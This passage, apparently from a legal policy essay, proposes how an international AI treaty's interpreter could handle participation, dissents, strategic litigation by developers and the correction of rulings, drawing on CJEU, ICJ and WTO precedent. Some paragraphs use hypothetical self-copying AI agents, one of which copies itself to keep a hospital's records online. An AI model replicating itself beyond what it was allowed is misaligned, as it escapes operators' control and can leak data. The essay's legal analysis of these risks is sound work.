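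The recent climate proceedings show how much wider participation can be. Three international courts were asked what states must do to protect the climate. The questions were nearly identical and the courts had no formal way to coordinate their answers, according to the foreword to Tigre and Rocha's collection of essays on the proceedings, *The Role of Advisory Opinions in International Law* (2025). The table compares the three proceedings with an ordinary CJEU reference.

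| Proceeding | Who could take part | Written submissions | Time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJEU reference | Parties, EU governments and institutions | Usually a handful | 16.9 months on average in 2025 |
| Law of the Sea Tribunal, 2024 | States and invited international organisations | More than 30 states, plus organisations | About 17 months |
| ICJ, 2025 | States and authorised international organisations | 91 statements, then 62 comments | Almost 28 months |
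| Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025 | Anyone | More than 250 | About 29 months |

The ICJ case began as a campaign by law students in the Pacific. Vanuatu, a country of about 300,000 people, took up the idea and persuaded the UN General Assembly to send the question. The ICJ then heard 96 states, many of which had never appeared before it. But campaign groups had no right to file, and under the ICJ's practice their statements do not enter the case file. The Inter-American Court was the most open of the three courts and also the slowest. A treaty could keep most of the benefit of openness by letting everyone file within the same two months and having the registry summarise submissions that make the same point.

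### Reasons, dissents and the size of the bench

The CJEU publishes one judgment in each case, without dissents or a vote count. Alter points out that a government therefore cannot tell whether the judge it nominated voted against its wishes. CJEU judges need this protection because they serve renewable six-year terms. But a judgment that has to satisfy every judge can be vague, and national courts cannot see how close the vote was. In 2017 Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack argued that states can give an international court no more than two of three qualities: independence, accountability through reappointment, and openness about how its members voted.

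An AI treaty could limit judges to a single term, so that governments could not punish them for a dissent by refusing to reappoint them. Governments might still punish them in other ways, as the American sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court show, so the interpreter could publish the vote count and the minority's reasons without naming the judges. If State B's court learned that four of nine judges had shared its reading, and why, it would know whether a second question was worth asking.

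The Advocate General's opinion partly makes up for the lack of dissents at the CJEU, because it sets out arguments that the judges may reject. But fewer than a third of cases now get an opinion. The parties also have no right to reply to it, so they may be unable to answer unsupported factual claims like those Schrepel found in the *Like Company* opinion.

Small benches also issue most judgments. Gaudissart reports that chambers of three judges closed 352 cases in 2025 and chambers of five closed 255. The 15-member Grand Chamber closed 35, down from 75 in 2024, when the court was clearing cases before some judges left. Small chambers suit a court that handles hundreds of routine questions a year. A ruling on an AI red line could expose people in every member country to prison, so the interpreter's full bench should hear every such case and invite the parties to comment on any independent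 opinion.

### When developers choose the cases

A large AI developer would have the same advantages as the lawyers Pavone studied, and far more money. The American legal scholar Marc Galanter explained in 1974 why frequent litigants tend to do well. They can settle the cases they are likely to lose and fight the ones that may produce a favourable rule. For example, the developer of a self-copying agent might settle quietly with a customer whose data a stray copy had leaked, then litigate over an agent that had copied itself to keep a hospital's records online, so the interpreter would hear only the hospital case.

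British shops used European law in a similar way. In the late 1980s the retailer B&Q opened on Sundays in breach of English law. When councils took it to court, it argued that the ban reduced sales of imported goods and so restricted trade between member states. In 1989 the CJEU left it to national courts to decide whether the ban went too far, and they reached conflicting decisions. B&Q and many other shops kept trading on Sundays until the CJEU upheld the ban in December 1992.

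Courts can reject an artificial dispute if they recognise it. Sundstrom recounts how Italian lawyers sent vermouth to an aunt across the French border so that they could challenge French taxes, and the CJEU refused to answer. But a developer does not need to invent a dispute when it can choose among hundreds of real ones. It can also end a case before the ruling by settling, because the CJEU normally closes a reference if the national court withdraws it, which often happens after a settlement. An AI treaty should let the interpreter finish a case when two authorities have already disagreed about the same words, even if the parties have settled.

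People whom an agent might harm often cannot bring a case. If copies of the agent threaten computer networks in general, no individual can show a personal injury, and a national court may refuse to hear a challenge. The treaty could require each state to let recognised public-interest groups challenge a regulator's decision that a system is lawful. The Aarhus Convention of 1998 offers a model. It gives members of the public, including groups that meet national criteria, access to courts over breaches of environmental law. Governments would reasonably want limits, such as requiring groups to have a record of relevant work and excluding those that a competitor finances.

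States without an AI industry have a right to file observations but few people able to write them, so the interpreter might hear only from states with companies to protect. That matters if Carrubba, Gabel and Hankla are right that CJEU judges consider how many governments support each side. The UN already runs funds that help poorer countries pay for cases at the ICJ and the Law of the Sea Tribunal. A levy on large developers could finance a similar fund for AI, which should cover engineers as well as lawyers.

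Judges will also depend on the company for much of their technical evidence, because it built the agent and holds the logs. The ICJ faced a similar problem in 2010, in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill. Both governments had included scientists in their legal teams, so neither could question the other's scientists. The ICJ said that such people should testify as experts or witnesses instead, and in a later case about Japanese whaling, both sides cross-examined scientists. Under an AI treaty, the company's engineers should face the same questioning in the national court. An independent laboratory should also be able to test the agent, because even an honest engineer may not know how it will behave.

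### Correcting a mistaken ruling

The quickest remedy is another reference, like the one that corrected the stem cell ruling. It requires a new case and a judge willing to refer it, and the interpreter has to admit that it was wrong. The CJEU can depart from its own precedents but seldom does so openly. In 1974 it held that the owner of the HAG coffee trade mark in one country could not stop imports sold under the same name by an unconnected owner in another, and in 1990 it reversed that decision. In *Keck* (1993) it narrowed its reading of the rule on free movement of goods, explaining that traders were increasingly using the rule to attack any law that limited their commercial freedom.

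If the CJEU misreads Article 5 of the AI Act, legislators can rewrite the article without waiting for judges to change their minds. As with most EU laws, the Commission must propose the change, and it needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing 65% of the population, and a majority in the European Parliament. Legislators rarely overrule the CJEU, according to Alter, because its rulings affect countries differently and those that benefit have no reason to help. Eleven years after *Laval*, the EU gave posted workers stronger rights to local pay, but it could not use ordinary legislation to alter the CJEU's reading of the treaties.

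Changing the treaties themselves is harder still. Governments managed it after the *Barber* judgment of 1990, which required equal treatment of men and women in company pensions. They feared enormous claims for past years, so they attached a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that limited the ruling to periods of work after the judgment. There were only 12 member states then, all worried about the cost, and they were already negotiating a new treaty. A few years later the British government sought to restrict the CJEU's powers, but other governments were unwilling to revisit them.

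The more states that must all accept an amendment, the less likely it is to pass. Suppose each state has a 95% chance of accepting and decides independently. The chance that all of them accept is about 74% for six states, 25% for 27 and 0.6% for 100. Real governments influence one another and trade concessions, so these figures are not forecasts. But a ruling usually benefits some governments, and any one of them can block a change that needs unanimity. Alter uses Scharpf's term "joint-decision trap" for this situation, in which the existing rule stays in force if governments cannot agree.

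Many global treaties avoid the trap by letting amendments bind only the states that accept them. For a disputed red line, that would bring back the original problem, because State A would follow the interpreter's ruling while State B followed the amendment.

A better solution is a vote that binds everyone. WTO members can adopt an authoritative interpretation of their agreements by a three-quarters majority, although they have never done so. In 2001, the United States, Canada and Mexico used a similar power to issue a binding note on how arbitrators should read their trade agreement's promise of fair treatment for foreign investors. Investors were already suing under that promise, and one tribunal said the note looked more like an amendment than an interpretation. A government being sued under a rule should not be able to change it before judgment.

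The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, goes further. A two-thirds vote of its parties, including majorities of both developing and developed countries, can tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind every party without ratification. Adding a chemical still requires an ordinary amendment.

An AI treaty could combine these models. Three-quarters of the parties could correct the interpreter's reading of an existing prohibition, provided they included a majority of the states that host leading developers and a majority of the other parties. The correction would apply only to later conduct and would not affect pending cases. Any new prohibition would still need ratification. If State B wanted to restore its lenient reading of "autonomously", it would have to persuade the countries whose servers the copies might reach.
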